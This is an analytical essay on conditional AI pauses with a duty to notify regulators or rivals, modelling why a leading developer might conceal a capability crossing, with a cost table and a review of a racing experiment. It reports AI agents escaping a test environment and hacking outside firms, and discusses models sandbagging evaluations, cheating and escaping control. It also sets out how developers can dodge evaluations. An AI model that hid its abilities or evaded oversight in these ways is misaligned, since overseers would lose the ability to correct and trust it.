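# Conditional AI pauses with a duty to notify, and the leader's incentive to conceal

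## What a conditional pause with a duty to notify consists of

A conditional pause is a commitment by a company or state to stop specified work on AI if a system reaches a capability level fixed in advance, and not to resume until stated conditions are met. Some proposals add a duty to notify, under which a company or state that finds its system has reached that level must tell someone else, such as a regulator, a rival company or a rival state. Conditional pauses are mostly meant to address dangers that AI might soon pose, such as giving expert help to people who want to build biological weapons, or designing its own successors faster than anyone can check the work.

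Suppose a company tests an unreleased model and finds that it can coach a person with no training in biology through making and releasing a dangerous pathogen. The rules that bind the company treat that ability as a threshold, so the company must report the crossing and pause. Nobody outside the company knows of the result yet. The closest rival would need four months to match what the leader has today. *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, Anthropic, 2026) reported that the length of task an AI can reliably complete was doubling roughly every four months. By that measure, the rival's best model handles tasks about half as long as the leader's.

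### From the threshold to the restart

*AI breakout time*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2026, lists several forms a threshold can take: a freeze of each company at its present level, a ceiling at the leader's level up to which laggards may climb, a fixed level of dangerous capability, and caps on chips or on the computation used in one training run. Chips and computation are easier to measure than capabilities, but they track danger only loosely. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor revoked in January 2025, required companies to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations and to disclose the results of their safety tests. But it did not require them to run specific tests or report particular capabilities, as *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out.

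A capability threshold is defined by a dangerous ability. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky 2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, gives the best-known worked example, which the case above follows. Its threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, is an AI model's ability to give a malicious actor, through interactive advice, a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. He suggests that "substantial" might mean more than 10 percent. He imagines an actor with no relevant expertise, probably a college education, and perhaps $50,000 and six months.

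The decisive test for such an ability would be to give novices the model and some basic equipment, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a control group that had no model. No one can run that test, so developers approximate it. They can set laboratory tasks that use a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, or ask the model questions about chemistry and biology, which costs far less. The questions are easier than the real task, so a poor score is decent evidence that the model is far from the threshold, but a good score shows only that it might be near. Karnofsky therefore proposes a buffer, which triggers the commitment when tests suggest that the tripwire is close. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early-warning alerts, or that they could not rule out that further testing would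 show a crossing. A duty to notify therefore has to specify whether developers must report a model when they cannot rule out that it has crossed the threshold.

A developer that crosses the threshold must then notify someone. In a government-run project of the kind Hastings-Woodhouse designs, technical teams would report to the project's board and nominated officials, to internal auditors and to a separate team that monitors risk. They would report at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed an ability listed in advance. For the last kind of report she wants an emergency channel, citing as precedent the CRITIC system, which US agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one. Speed matters in the opening case because, if the only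 duty were a quarterly report, a company that crossed the threshold the day after filing one could keep working for nearly three months of its four-month lead without breaking any rule.

A pause can stop release, internal use or training, and the company gives up much more in some cases than in others. Under a ban on release it loses sales but can continue its research, while a halt to training delays the next model. Internal use is easy to overlook, but a developer that stopped training and let its staff keep using the new model would still be speeding up work on its successor. Anthropic says that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase. In Karnofsky's example, which goes further than a ban on release, a developer that could not keep the model's weights (the trained numbers that make it work) from terrorists, or could not stop users from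 getting weapons advice out of it, should neither deploy the model nor even store it, and would probably have to pause development once warning signs appeared.

The most important question for the leader is whether rivals must stop as well. If a leader with a four-month lead pauses for three months while its rival keeps working at the same speed, the leader restarts one month ahead. If the pause lasts six months, the rival reaches the threshold after four. A rival that is bound by the same rules and obeys them stops there, so the leader loses its lead but is not overtaken. A rival that is outside the rules, or that hides its own crossing, has two months to pull ahead before the leader restarts. A matched pause, in which one party's report obliges the others to stop at once, would keep the gap at four months, provided that everyone really stopped.

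Karnofsky suggests a looser protection for developers, in which an early, voluntary commitment could include an "escape clause" that releases a developer if someone outside the commitment comes close to building more capable models. The leader would decide whether four months behind counts as "close".

The end of the pause needs to be defined as carefully as its start. Anthropic holds that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. In the weapons example, the pause lifts when the protections are in place. Hastings-Woodhouse would make the project pass formal checkpoints, each requiring a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses an acceptable risk. Karnofsky's 2023 forum post *We're not ready*, written before the Carnegie paper, sets a stricter condition. The pause he would have liked ends once it is clear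 how to advance some way further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and resumes before the next risky step. He thought this sequence might plausibly run for decades. How much a leader would lose by reporting differs greatly between these rules, and under Karnofsky's the leader could not know the amount in advance.

### Telling, stopping, and doing both

A duty to notify can exist without any pause. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose such a duty in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. Developers would report evidence of dangerous capabilities to government, other developers and independent experts, and the recipients would decide what to do. The leader would keep working, so any harm to it from reporting would come from what rivals learn and what the government does next. To limit what rivals learn, the proposal sends details of training methods and planned models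 only to government, and shares information only with developers that contribute some. Kolt and colleagues concede that it is sometimes hard to decide what to withhold from rivals, because a technique for aligning a model (getting it to behave as its developers intend) can be both a safety measure and a capability. A laggard that learns some ability exists also learns that it is achievable, even if the report omits every technical detail.

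A pause can also exist without notification. The developer stops under its own policy and need not tell anyone. It loses time but has no one to deceive, and outsiders cannot know whether it kept its word. The developer is tempted to read the test generously or to decide that the policy allows it to continue. Policies are often loose enough to permit this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the policies of twelve companies and found that most used phrases such as "may consider" for actions as weighty as pausing development.

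Combining the duty to pause with the duty to notify changes the leader's position more than either duty does alone, because reporting now triggers the pause. A leader that reports honestly loses working time and reveals to its rivals that it has stopped, and it can avoid both by staying silent. A government that wanted only information might therefore learn more by asking for reports without requiring a pause, but it would then have no assurance that anyone stopped.

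A middle course is to set two thresholds, one for reporting and a higher one for pausing. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a significant buffer between the capabilities that staff must report and those that would trigger a pause. In the opening case, the company would have had to report months earlier, when its model could get a novice through some of the steps, but it could have kept working after the report. Reporting early disrupts the company's work little at the time, and it means that people outside the team are already watching when the model nears the pause threshold, which makes it harder for the company to stay silent later. A leader that foresees this has some reason to withhold the early report too, but less than if reporting stopped its work immediately.

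### Why wait for a condition

The conditional form grew out of an argument over whether to pause at once. In *We're not ready*, Karnofsky put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI at somewhere between 10 and 90 percent if developers built sufficiently advanced systems soon and without changing course. He wrote that, if it were up to him, the world would immediately pause general improvements in capability, algorithmic advances that could contribute significantly to them, and new hardware for large training runs. (He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI.) But he doubted that a coalition for such a pause existed, because some people thought the risks far-fetched, while others expected safety work to keep up or cared more about the United States staying ahead of other countries. He thought all of them could accept that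 certain findings would justify a pause.

The Carnegie paper generalized this into the if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs time to add them. Three companies had published detailed policies of this kind by then, and twelve had published some kind of safety framework by the end of 2025.

The simplest reason to make a pause conditional is that a developer below the threshold gives up little beyond the expense of testing and preparing, whereas an immediate pause stops work that every developer is already doing. A conditional pause is also easier to agree on. Karnofsky argues that people who expect the dangerous ability soon will expect the commitment to bring protections soon, while people who expect it late or never can sign because they believe it will require little more than some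 tests. A later stop also gives safety researchers more capable models to study during the pause. And an immediate pause that was only partial could backfire. If only large training runs were banned, for instance, algorithms would keep improving and hardware would keep accumulating, and progress after the ban might be extraordinarily fast.

The argument from agreement has a weakness that affects notification. It works because the parties disagree about whether they will ever have to pause. Once a party crosses the threshold, that disagreement is over, and the leader must pause first. The leader may have signed because it expected never to be in this position, and it now finds the commitment much harder to keep than it was to make.

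One objection to any condition is that it may trigger the pause too late. Some dangers arise before testing is finished. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that thieves could steal the weights of a model in internal use, and that a sufficiently powerful model might escape human control during training. A model might also hide its abilities from the people testing it. *AI breakout time* warns that progress accelerates because each generation of models helps build the next, so going from 80 to 100 percent of the way to dangerous capability takes less time than going from 60 to 80. Even if models at 80 percent were harmless, a threshold there might leave a rule-breaker so close to dangerous capability that nobody would catch it in time.

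The usual reply is to set the threshold lower to leave a margin for surprises, but the size of that margin is crucial. The LessWrong essay proposes two to three years between the permitted level and the dangerous one, modeled on the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which aimed to keep that country at least a year away from a bomb. But its author thinks AI systems capable of fully improving themselves are only one or two years off. On those numbers, the leading companies have already passed the threshold, so the conditional pause would take effect immediately. The essay accordingly suggests destroying the weights of several current models.

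Some people accept that result. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiating an international slowdown, because he thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years. He was responding to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), in which Anthropic's chief executive calls a pause infeasible and undesirable and prefers pacing, which means slowing the frontier enough to steer it safely. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That is also a conditional pause, but a loose one, since it has no stated threshold and the developer alone decides whether the condition is met.

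A conditional pause depends on someone admitting that a threshold has been crossed, and the leading party would be the first with anything to admit. An immediate pause would avoid this problem, although parties could still cheat by working in secret.

### Who owes the report to whom

When the duty is between companies, the leader must notify its rivals, who gain most from the news. A rival that learns the leader has crossed the threshold learns how far ahead the leader is and, if the leader must stop, that there is time to catch up. But the leader's pause would be bearable if its rivals also held back, which is why some schemes, such as the coordinated pausing that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023, have developers notify one another and stop together.

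A report to government can stay secret from competitors, and a government with the right laws can inspect the reporting company and order its domestic rivals to stop. According to Kolt and colleagues, the recipient would need the security to protect the information, the technical competence to understand it, the legal authority and resources to act on it, and enough independence to act impartially. They describe this combination as a new capability that governments would have to develop. Law in this area is new, though California and the European Union already attach legal duties to companies' safety frameworks. A national regulator's authority also ends at the border, so if the rival four months behind is abroad, the regulator can halt only the company that reported.

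The last kind, a duty between states, is the least developed. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommended in 2026 that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare means of verification. It cited a call that July by more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies for the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. The two governments have also taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. An incident hotline falls short of a duty to report a crossing, since a model can pass a threshold in a laboratory test without anything going wrong. A duty between states also requires the company to report honestly to its government, and the government then to tell a rival power honestly that its own side is ahead and about to stop. The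 Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* (2026) treats a conditional, coordinated slowdown with agreed risk thresholds as the serious version of the pause proposal, but its author doubts that the world still has the political capacity to stop.

At every level, the arrangement starts with a fact that only the leader knows at first. It is unclear whether the company in the opening case would report its test result, because under the rules it would lose some or all of its four-month lead by telling the truth.

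## Why a leader might hide a crossing: the argument premise by premise

The argument that a leader will hide a crossing has six premises. If all of them hold, a purely self-interested leader does better by not reporting the crossing.

1. The leader alone knows that its system has crossed the threshold.
2. Reporting the crossing forces the leader to pause.
3. Laggards keep working during the pause.
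4. The ground that the leader would lose is valuable to it.
5. Outsiders are unlikely to discover the concealment in time.
6. The danger of the system is not enough, on its own, to make the leader stop.

Each premise can be more or less true, so it helps to compare what the leader would lose by disclosing with what it would lose by concealing. Let T be the length of the pause in months, ρ (rho) the number of months rivals gain on the leader for each month of pause, and v the value to the leader of one month of lead. Let H be the leader's own benefit from stopping, such as a smaller chance of being harmed by its own system. Let q be the chance that someone discovers the concealment, and F the leader's resulting loss from penalties, damaged trust and forced delay.

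A leader that reports loses v·ρ·T and gains H. A leader that conceals and keeps working has an expected loss of q·F. It therefore conceals when

v·ρ·T > H + q·F.

Suppose the pause lasts six months (T = 6), rivals work at full speed throughout (ρ = 1), a month of lead is worth 10 units (v = 10), stopping is worth 15 (H = 15), and the loss from discovery is 100 (F = 100). If the leader reports, it loses lead worth 60 and gains 15 from stopping, a net loss of 45. If it conceals, its expected loss is 100q, so it conceals unless q is at least 0.45. Now suppose rivals gain only a fifth of a month for each month of pause (ρ = 0.2). The lead lost by reporting is then worth only 12, less than the 15 gained by stopping, so the leader does better to report even if concealment could never be discovered.

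The numbers in this example are invented and serve only to show which changes matter most. Nobody has measured v or F for a real developer. H in particular can change. If rivals will soon cross the same threshold, the leader's pause delays the danger by only a few months, so the benefit of stopping shrinks.

| Case | Cost of reporting (v·ρ·T) | H | The leader reports if q is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
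| Starting case | 60 | 15 | 0.45 |
| Rivals will soon cross too | 60 | 5 | 0.55 |
| Pause of six weeks | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Rivals gain little (ρ = 0.2) | 12 | 15 | 0 |
| Rivals gain little but will soon cross too | 12 | 5 | 0.07 |

The condition leaves out a lot. It values every month of lead equally, although the month in which a rival catches up probably matters more than the month before it. It also assumes that the leader calculates whether to keep its promise, and some people keep promises without calculating.

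### What outsiders know, and when they learn it

The premise that only the leader knows about the crossing looks doubtful, because staff in the industry talk to reporters. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who said that both companies held unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sold. An Anthropic mathematician had already used an unreleased version of Claude to publicly present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. Staff also move between companies, and an engineer who joins a rival knows roughly what the old employer's best model can do.

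But leaks of this kind lack the detail a regulator would need before ordering anyone to stop. Mills's sources described models that were hard to contain in internal tests. They did not say that a particular model had passed a particular test for weapons advice. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, warns that a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model without officials knowing it existed.

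Developers also normally say little about their internal models, so it is hard to tell when one is concealing a crossing. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used a chart from METR, an independent evaluator, to compare Anthropic's internal models with its public ones between late February and late September 2026. The internal models averaged about five points higher on the chart's capability index. A rival that judged Anthropic by its products would have underestimated its capabilities for most of that time.

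Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects this gap to grow. A release requires safeguards, legal work and extra training, all of which slow down research, and as progress speeds up, a delay of the same number of weeks means a larger difference in capability. He adds that companies may come to fear that each stronger release will provoke the government or the public, while doing the same work privately would not. Keeping a model internal is concealment only if someone is entitled to know about it. Under a duty to notify, a company could therefore hide a crossing just by continuing to keep its models internal.

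Discovery also has to come in time. Suppose a secret has a 5 percent chance of getting out in any month. Over a six-month pause, the chance of discovery is about 26 percent, well short of the 45 percent that would deter the leader in the starting case. Over a year it reaches 46 percent, but by then the leader has had a year of uninterrupted work and may be much stronger when it is penalized than when it broke the rule. The observation lag, the time before an advance inside a developer becomes visible to rivals, matters for the same reason.

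Insiders could shorten the wait. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the passage on LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One commenter asked whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway. Another replied that someone would blow the whistle if the pause were a cover for racing ahead. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, also suggests that interviewing whistleblowers and protecting them legally might be enough to check how companies use their computing power, provided that the government imposed harsh penalties. The group would still prefer to have auditors inside the companies.

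Reputation gives a leader more to lose from getting caught, and it can also reward honesty. Amodei says that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. A company that recruits this way has a lot to lose if it is caught hiding a crossing. But a company has less reason to protect its reputation if it expects to need it less in the future. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post thought Anthropic was unlikely to fake a pause now, because it would lose trust for a very minor gain, but made an exception for the last few months before superintelligence. If a leader believes that its next system will settle the race, F shrinks as v grows. Reputation therefore deters hiding an early crossing more than hiding a late one.

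### What the pause would cost

A pause that halts only pretraining may delay the leader very little. Lifland and his colleagues estimated that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay, with research continuing, would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though they suspect their model slightly understates the effect. If the delay scaled proportionally, a six-month halt to pretraining would set the leader back by about nine to thirteen days. In the starting case, reporting would then lose the leader 3 or 4 units instead of 60, and the leader would have no reason to hide anything.

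Other kinds of restraint would cause more delay. The same forecasters estimated that keeping each new model out of AI research for its first 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of that research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of very wide distributions. A leader would lose little by reporting a crossing if the pause it triggered stopped very little, but such a pause would also add very little safety.

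People in the industry largely agree that laggards would keep working. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that the employees calling for international pacing acknowledged that no single company could risk slowing down by itself. But the AI Futures Project argues that a slowdown in the United States would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to distill from (train their own models on the outputs of) and worse algorithms to steal. Heavy copying should therefore push ρ below one, but mainly after the laggard has caught up, because the leader's existing models can still be copied during the pause. Since the laggard can close the gap quickly before it slows down, its reliance on copying does more to keep the leader from being overtaken than to preserve the lead.

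More hopefully, rivals might learn caution from the report itself. A leader that says "our system can do this, and we have stopped" warns its competitors as well as giving them an opening. An incident in the summer of 2026 provides a partial test. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its own training. In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that the incident was one of two things that had convinced him that AI companies must slow down, and that every frontier company should act as if it had happened to them.

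So a rival did become more cautious within about two months, but it did not stop. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators (outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access) and left limits on the pace of progress to coordination among companies. Its pretraining delay came in November, and Amodei said no incident had prompted it. OpenAI had disclosed a breach, which mainly shows that something has gone wrong, whereas rivals would also learn from a report of a crossing that a prize is within reach.

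Among states, the news could even make laggards speed up. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) warns that even the belief that an adversary is months from a breakthrough can destabilize international order, because rivals act on rumors. If a report led laggards to invest heavily and gain 1.2 months for each month of pause, the leader in the example would lose 72 by reporting, and would conceal unless q reached 0.57. A matched pause is meant to push ρ towards zero without relying on rivals' caution.

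The value of the lost ground depends on what the leader thinks it is racing for. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, Amodei said that Anthropic had held back its first version of Claude for roughly six months, just before ChatGPT appeared, because it was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to start a race. He thought the delay had "real commercial consequences". This is one executive's account of a decision that reflects well on him, but few people in the industry would dispute that missing that moment was commercially costly. On competition between states, Anthropic has argued that democracies should secure a commanding lead by 2028 to avoid a neck-and-neck race with China's Communist Party.

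Not everyone accepts that such leads are worth so much. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that attacks by rivals, or the threat of them, can keep an advanced developer from rushing ahead and make a large advantage harder to achieve. In its table of payoffs, a party whose rival does not race gets 3 units whether it races or not. The paper makes one exception, for an intelligence explosion in which each generation of AI quickly builds the next. It says this could turn a small lead into a decisive one, but would also raise the risk of AI systems taking over. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two competing states, finds that a mutual pause becomes more stable as the winner's advantage shrinks. It also finds that confidence that superintelligence is possible encourages racing, while moderate doubt makes pausing rational in more cases. A crossing would presumably remove some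 of that doubt, at least for the leader, and so raise v just when the duty to report applies.

A leader with a long lead would probably report. If it is two years ahead and pauses for six months, it is still eighteen months ahead. If it cares mainly about staying in front, each of those six months might be worth 2 units instead of 10, so it would lose 12 units by reporting. H would also be higher, because nobody else would be about to build the same dangerous system.

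It is hard to find one, however. In the passage that StanislavKrym posted, Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, which is why he calls a six-week delay "very substantial". On those figures, a six-month pause could use up a leader's whole advantage. Close competition favors concealment because it makes each month of lead more valuable and reduces the benefit of stopping.

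### How paid players behaved in a race

Most of these claims about racing come from theory or from interested parties. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some behavioral evidence. The researchers paired strangers online and asked each to run a company in a technological race. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately. Against a Safe opponent, it earned 2.4 experimental units, compared with 1 for Safe, and against an Unsafe opponent it earned 2, compared with 0.6.

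The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winning or tied player could suffer a setback that wiped out everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

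The experimenters recruited 471 people. After dropouts, timeouts and failed comprehension tests, they analyzed 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. Players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and about 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had registered a prediction that players would be safer at 90 percent than at 60, but it failed. Their prediction that a player's general appetite for risk would matter also failed.

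The results about the race itself come from post hoc analyses. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the opponent's previous move. In the fullest statistical model, for a player who had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe next by about 1.8. Position in the race had a weaker effect. After a round in which both had played Safe, each step of lead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the model left out the player's first move. If the player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect of a lead was slightly in the opposite direction. The evidence that players respond to Unsafe moves with Unsafe moves is therefore fairly solid, but the paper's title overstates the evidence on falling behind.

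The experiment's evidence on the concealment argument is mostly about whether laggards keep going and whether danger makes anyone stop. Players tended to respond to Safe play by playing Safe themselves, which gives some support to the hope that a leader's restraint might spread. But many kept choosing Unsafe at a high risk of losing everything, and raising that risk from 60 to 90 percent made no measurable difference. Where position had the expected effect at all, the leader was the more careful player, which is awkward for the argument. The experiment did not test concealment, because each player saw the other's moves, progress and accumulated risk, and nobody had anything to report.

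The experiment also doesn't show how large these effects would be for companies or states. The participants were individuals who could earn a bonus of at most £5 in about twenty minutes, and the setback hurt only the player. A company has investors, lawyers and employees who may resign in protest, and it expects to face the same regulators next year. A government faces rivals with armies. Such organizations might be more careful than a participant playing for £2, or they might be much less careful, because the prize is larger and most of the harm would fall on other people.

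### Whether fear would stop the leader anyway

A developer that has just built something dangerous is the closest to it, and may want to stop for its own sake. OpenAI paused training after the breach, and Anthropic held back its first model. Some of the insiders who spoke to Mills thought the companies should stop training new models altogether. A leader that is going to stop anyway loses the same amount of its lead whether or not it reports the crossing. Silence would only keep its rivals from learning that it has stopped.

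This kind of fear may be weaker than it looks, because the leader bears only part of the harm. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that firms that deploy AI agents without verifying their work keep the gains while spreading the risk over everyone else. H counts only the leader's own share of the harm avoided, and that share depends on the threshold. If a model can coach a terrorist through making a pathogen, most of the victims will be outside the company, which can also partly protect itself by not releasing the model. If a model might escape its developer's control, the developer is among the first at risk. Fear should therefore give leaders a stronger reason to report loss-of-control crossings than weapons crossings.

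A leader can also be sincerely afraid and still conclude that it must keep going. Commenting on StanislavKrym's post, the user RogerDearnaley imagined a developer that puts the chance of a good outcome at 80 percent if it builds advanced AI quickly and 60 percent if someone else does. By its own estimate, stopping alone would lower the chance of a good outcome by up to 20 percentage points. H is therefore negative for that developer, and greater confidence in its own carefulness makes H more negative. Every leading developer can reason this way about the others, but they cannot all be right. Governments may reason similarly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to lag behind a rival.

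In theory, fear of a disaster can outweigh a leader's incentive to race if the danger is great enough. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. In one example with an intermediate level of risk, the rival races throughout, and the leader can either race too or slow to the pace of safety until the rival catches up. The leader's payoff is 0.3396 if it slows down and 0.3448, about 1.5 percent more, if it races. At higher levels of risk, the leader does better by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does.

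The firms in this model care only about their own profits, so the result holds even if they have no conscience. But the leader must know how large the risk is. A real leader would have to estimate the risk itself, and it would have a strong interest in keeping the estimate low.

### Refusing in the open

A leader that does not want to pause can refuse openly instead of hiding the crossing. Its rivals and its government would then know its intentions, whereas concealment would leave them believing that it is below the threshold or keeping its promise. Amodei refused in advance by stating that a pause is infeasible and undesirable, so it is already public that Anthropic does not plan to stop under present conditions. A leader could also report the crossing and then decline to pause, which would meet half of the duty.

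Let R be the leader's loss from open refusal, including fines, public anger and whatever rivals learn from it. The leader now loses v·ρ·T − H by reporting and pausing, q·F by concealing, or R by refusing. Refusing is the best choice when R is smaller than both of the other losses. In the starting case, with a 30 percent chance of discovery, the leader would lose 45 by reporting and 30 by concealing, so it refuses openly if R is below 30.

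Where commitments are voluntary, R is often low. A leader that refuses openly breaks no law, and it can offer reasons that many people accept, such as the danger of letting an authoritarian state get ahead. It also doesn't have to keep a secret among hundreds of employees for months. Refusal may hurt a state more, even though no one can fine it, because a rival that hears the refusal may respond by racing harder or attacking the state's data centers. That gives states more reason to pretend to comply.

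Raising legal penalties can push a leader from open refusal to concealment. Suppose the chance of discovery is 20 percent, which makes the expected loss from concealment 20, and the loss from refusing openly is 10. The leader refuses openly, so the government knows it has not complied. If the government then raises the penalty until the loss from refusing is 40, but does not improve detection, the leader switches to concealment. The government no longer sees any open refusals, just as if the leader had complied, while the leader continues its work.

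## Not knowing, not testing and vague thresholds

A developer can avoid reporting, without refusing or lying, if it never finds out that its model has crossed the threshold. The company in the opening case had something to report only because it ran the test. If it had put the test off for six months, or run a less thorough one, it could have truthfully told the regulator that it did not know of any crossing.

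In the starting case, the leader loses a net 45 if it reports, and 100 if someone catches it hiding a crossing it knew about. Suppose a developer that merely failed to test loses only 20 when someone finds out, because nobody can show that it knew anything. Not testing then beats reporting even if discovery is certain. But the developer runs a risk that a deliberate concealer avoids, because it doesn't know what it has built and can't guard against it.

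### Ways to have nothing to report

Delay is easy because developers mostly set their own timetables. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes safety frameworks as guidelines in which developers specify dangerous capabilities in advance and say how and when they will test for them. If a framework calls for tests only before public release, the company can use a model internally for months before anyone tests it. Outside tests can also come late. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR has limited capacity, so it may not measure a public model until some time after its release, or may skip it.

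A developer can also test on time but weakly. A model's score depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out its abilities. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* makes separate predictions for plain agents and for agents with optimized tools and prompts, because the two perform so differently on the same benchmarks. A developer that tests only the plain form can honestly report a low score, even though users who later spend months on the model may get far more out of it.

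Some thresholds are vague enough that a developer can dispute whether a model has crossed them, whatever it scores on tests. Karnofsky's tripwire depends on a "substantial" chance of success in a trial that no one can run, so a developer whose model answers biology questions well can keep debating what the answers imply. A precisely worded duty, on the other hand, can miss serious events. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, California said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, the state's frontier AI law.

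A developer that writes its own threshold can also raise it as its models get close, and some might do so for good reasons. Honest revisions to a test can change its results considerably. When METR (2026) updated its pool of test tasks in January, its estimate of how long capabilities had taken to double since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thought the new tasks were better, and it had no product whose release depended on the result. A developer with such a product could shift its own results as much through a series of changes that each look reasonable.

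### Evasion and honest doubt

Good tests are expensive and the science is young, so each of these choices can be innocent. To judge whether it is, an outsider has to look at how the developer chose its tests as well as at the scores. A pass mark that the developer wrote down before anyone saw a result is more credible than one it changed after a worrying pilot run. If a company tunes prompts and pays for extra computing to raise the benchmark scores it advertises, but runs its weapons tests on default settings, a limited budget is a weak excuse. Internal messages in which staff predict that a model will cross a threshold, when no test is scheduled, would also count against the developer.

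The most telling evidence that a developer wants to know the answer is probably that it orders a harder test after an ambiguous result. A developer that benefits from the ambiguity will leave the result unresolved.

METR tried to collect evidence of this kind when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, as its *Progress Report* (2025) describes. An AI system reviewed GPT-5's written reasoning for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming. The review suggested that it probably was not, though it had cheated in many cases. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", and its answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. A checklist depends on the company's word, but a company that wants to hide something the checklist covers must give a false answer instead of just leaving it out.

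Sometimes even full access would not settle whether a company is gaming a limit. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training and can also be expressed as perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model that never produced the letter Z would have an infinitely bad score and could still be extremely capable. Auditors who read the training code and data would notice that trick. But a model's loss could also get worse as a side effect of changing how the company splits text into units, or of training the model to predict several units at once. The three forecasters think it may be unclear whether changes like these count as gaming.

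The uncertainty can extend to people inside the company. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), assessors saw confidential evidence on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to put it together. If a threshold depended on that speedup, an honest developer might not know whether it had crossed the threshold. A rule that punishes only knowing concealment would be very hard to enforce here. It is easier to prove that a developer skipped a required test.

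### When silence gives the answer away

Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), showed that under certain conditions a party with private information can't gain by keeping quiet. Everyone must know that the party has the information, and the party must be able to prove it at no cost and unable to lie about it.

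Suppose a developer has tested a model, and the regulator would order a pause of 0, 2, 4 or 6 months if it saw the result, with each length equally likely. If the developer says nothing, the regulator orders the average of the pauses it would give the developers it expects to stay silent if it saw their results.

1. If every developer kept quiet, the regulator would order 3 months for each. Developers whose results call for 0 or 2 months would do better to show them.
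2. That leaves results of 4 and 6, so silence now brings 5 months. The developer with a result of 4 shows it.
3. Only the worst result is left. The regulator reads silence as a 6 and orders six months, so the developer with the most to hide gains nothing by hiding it.

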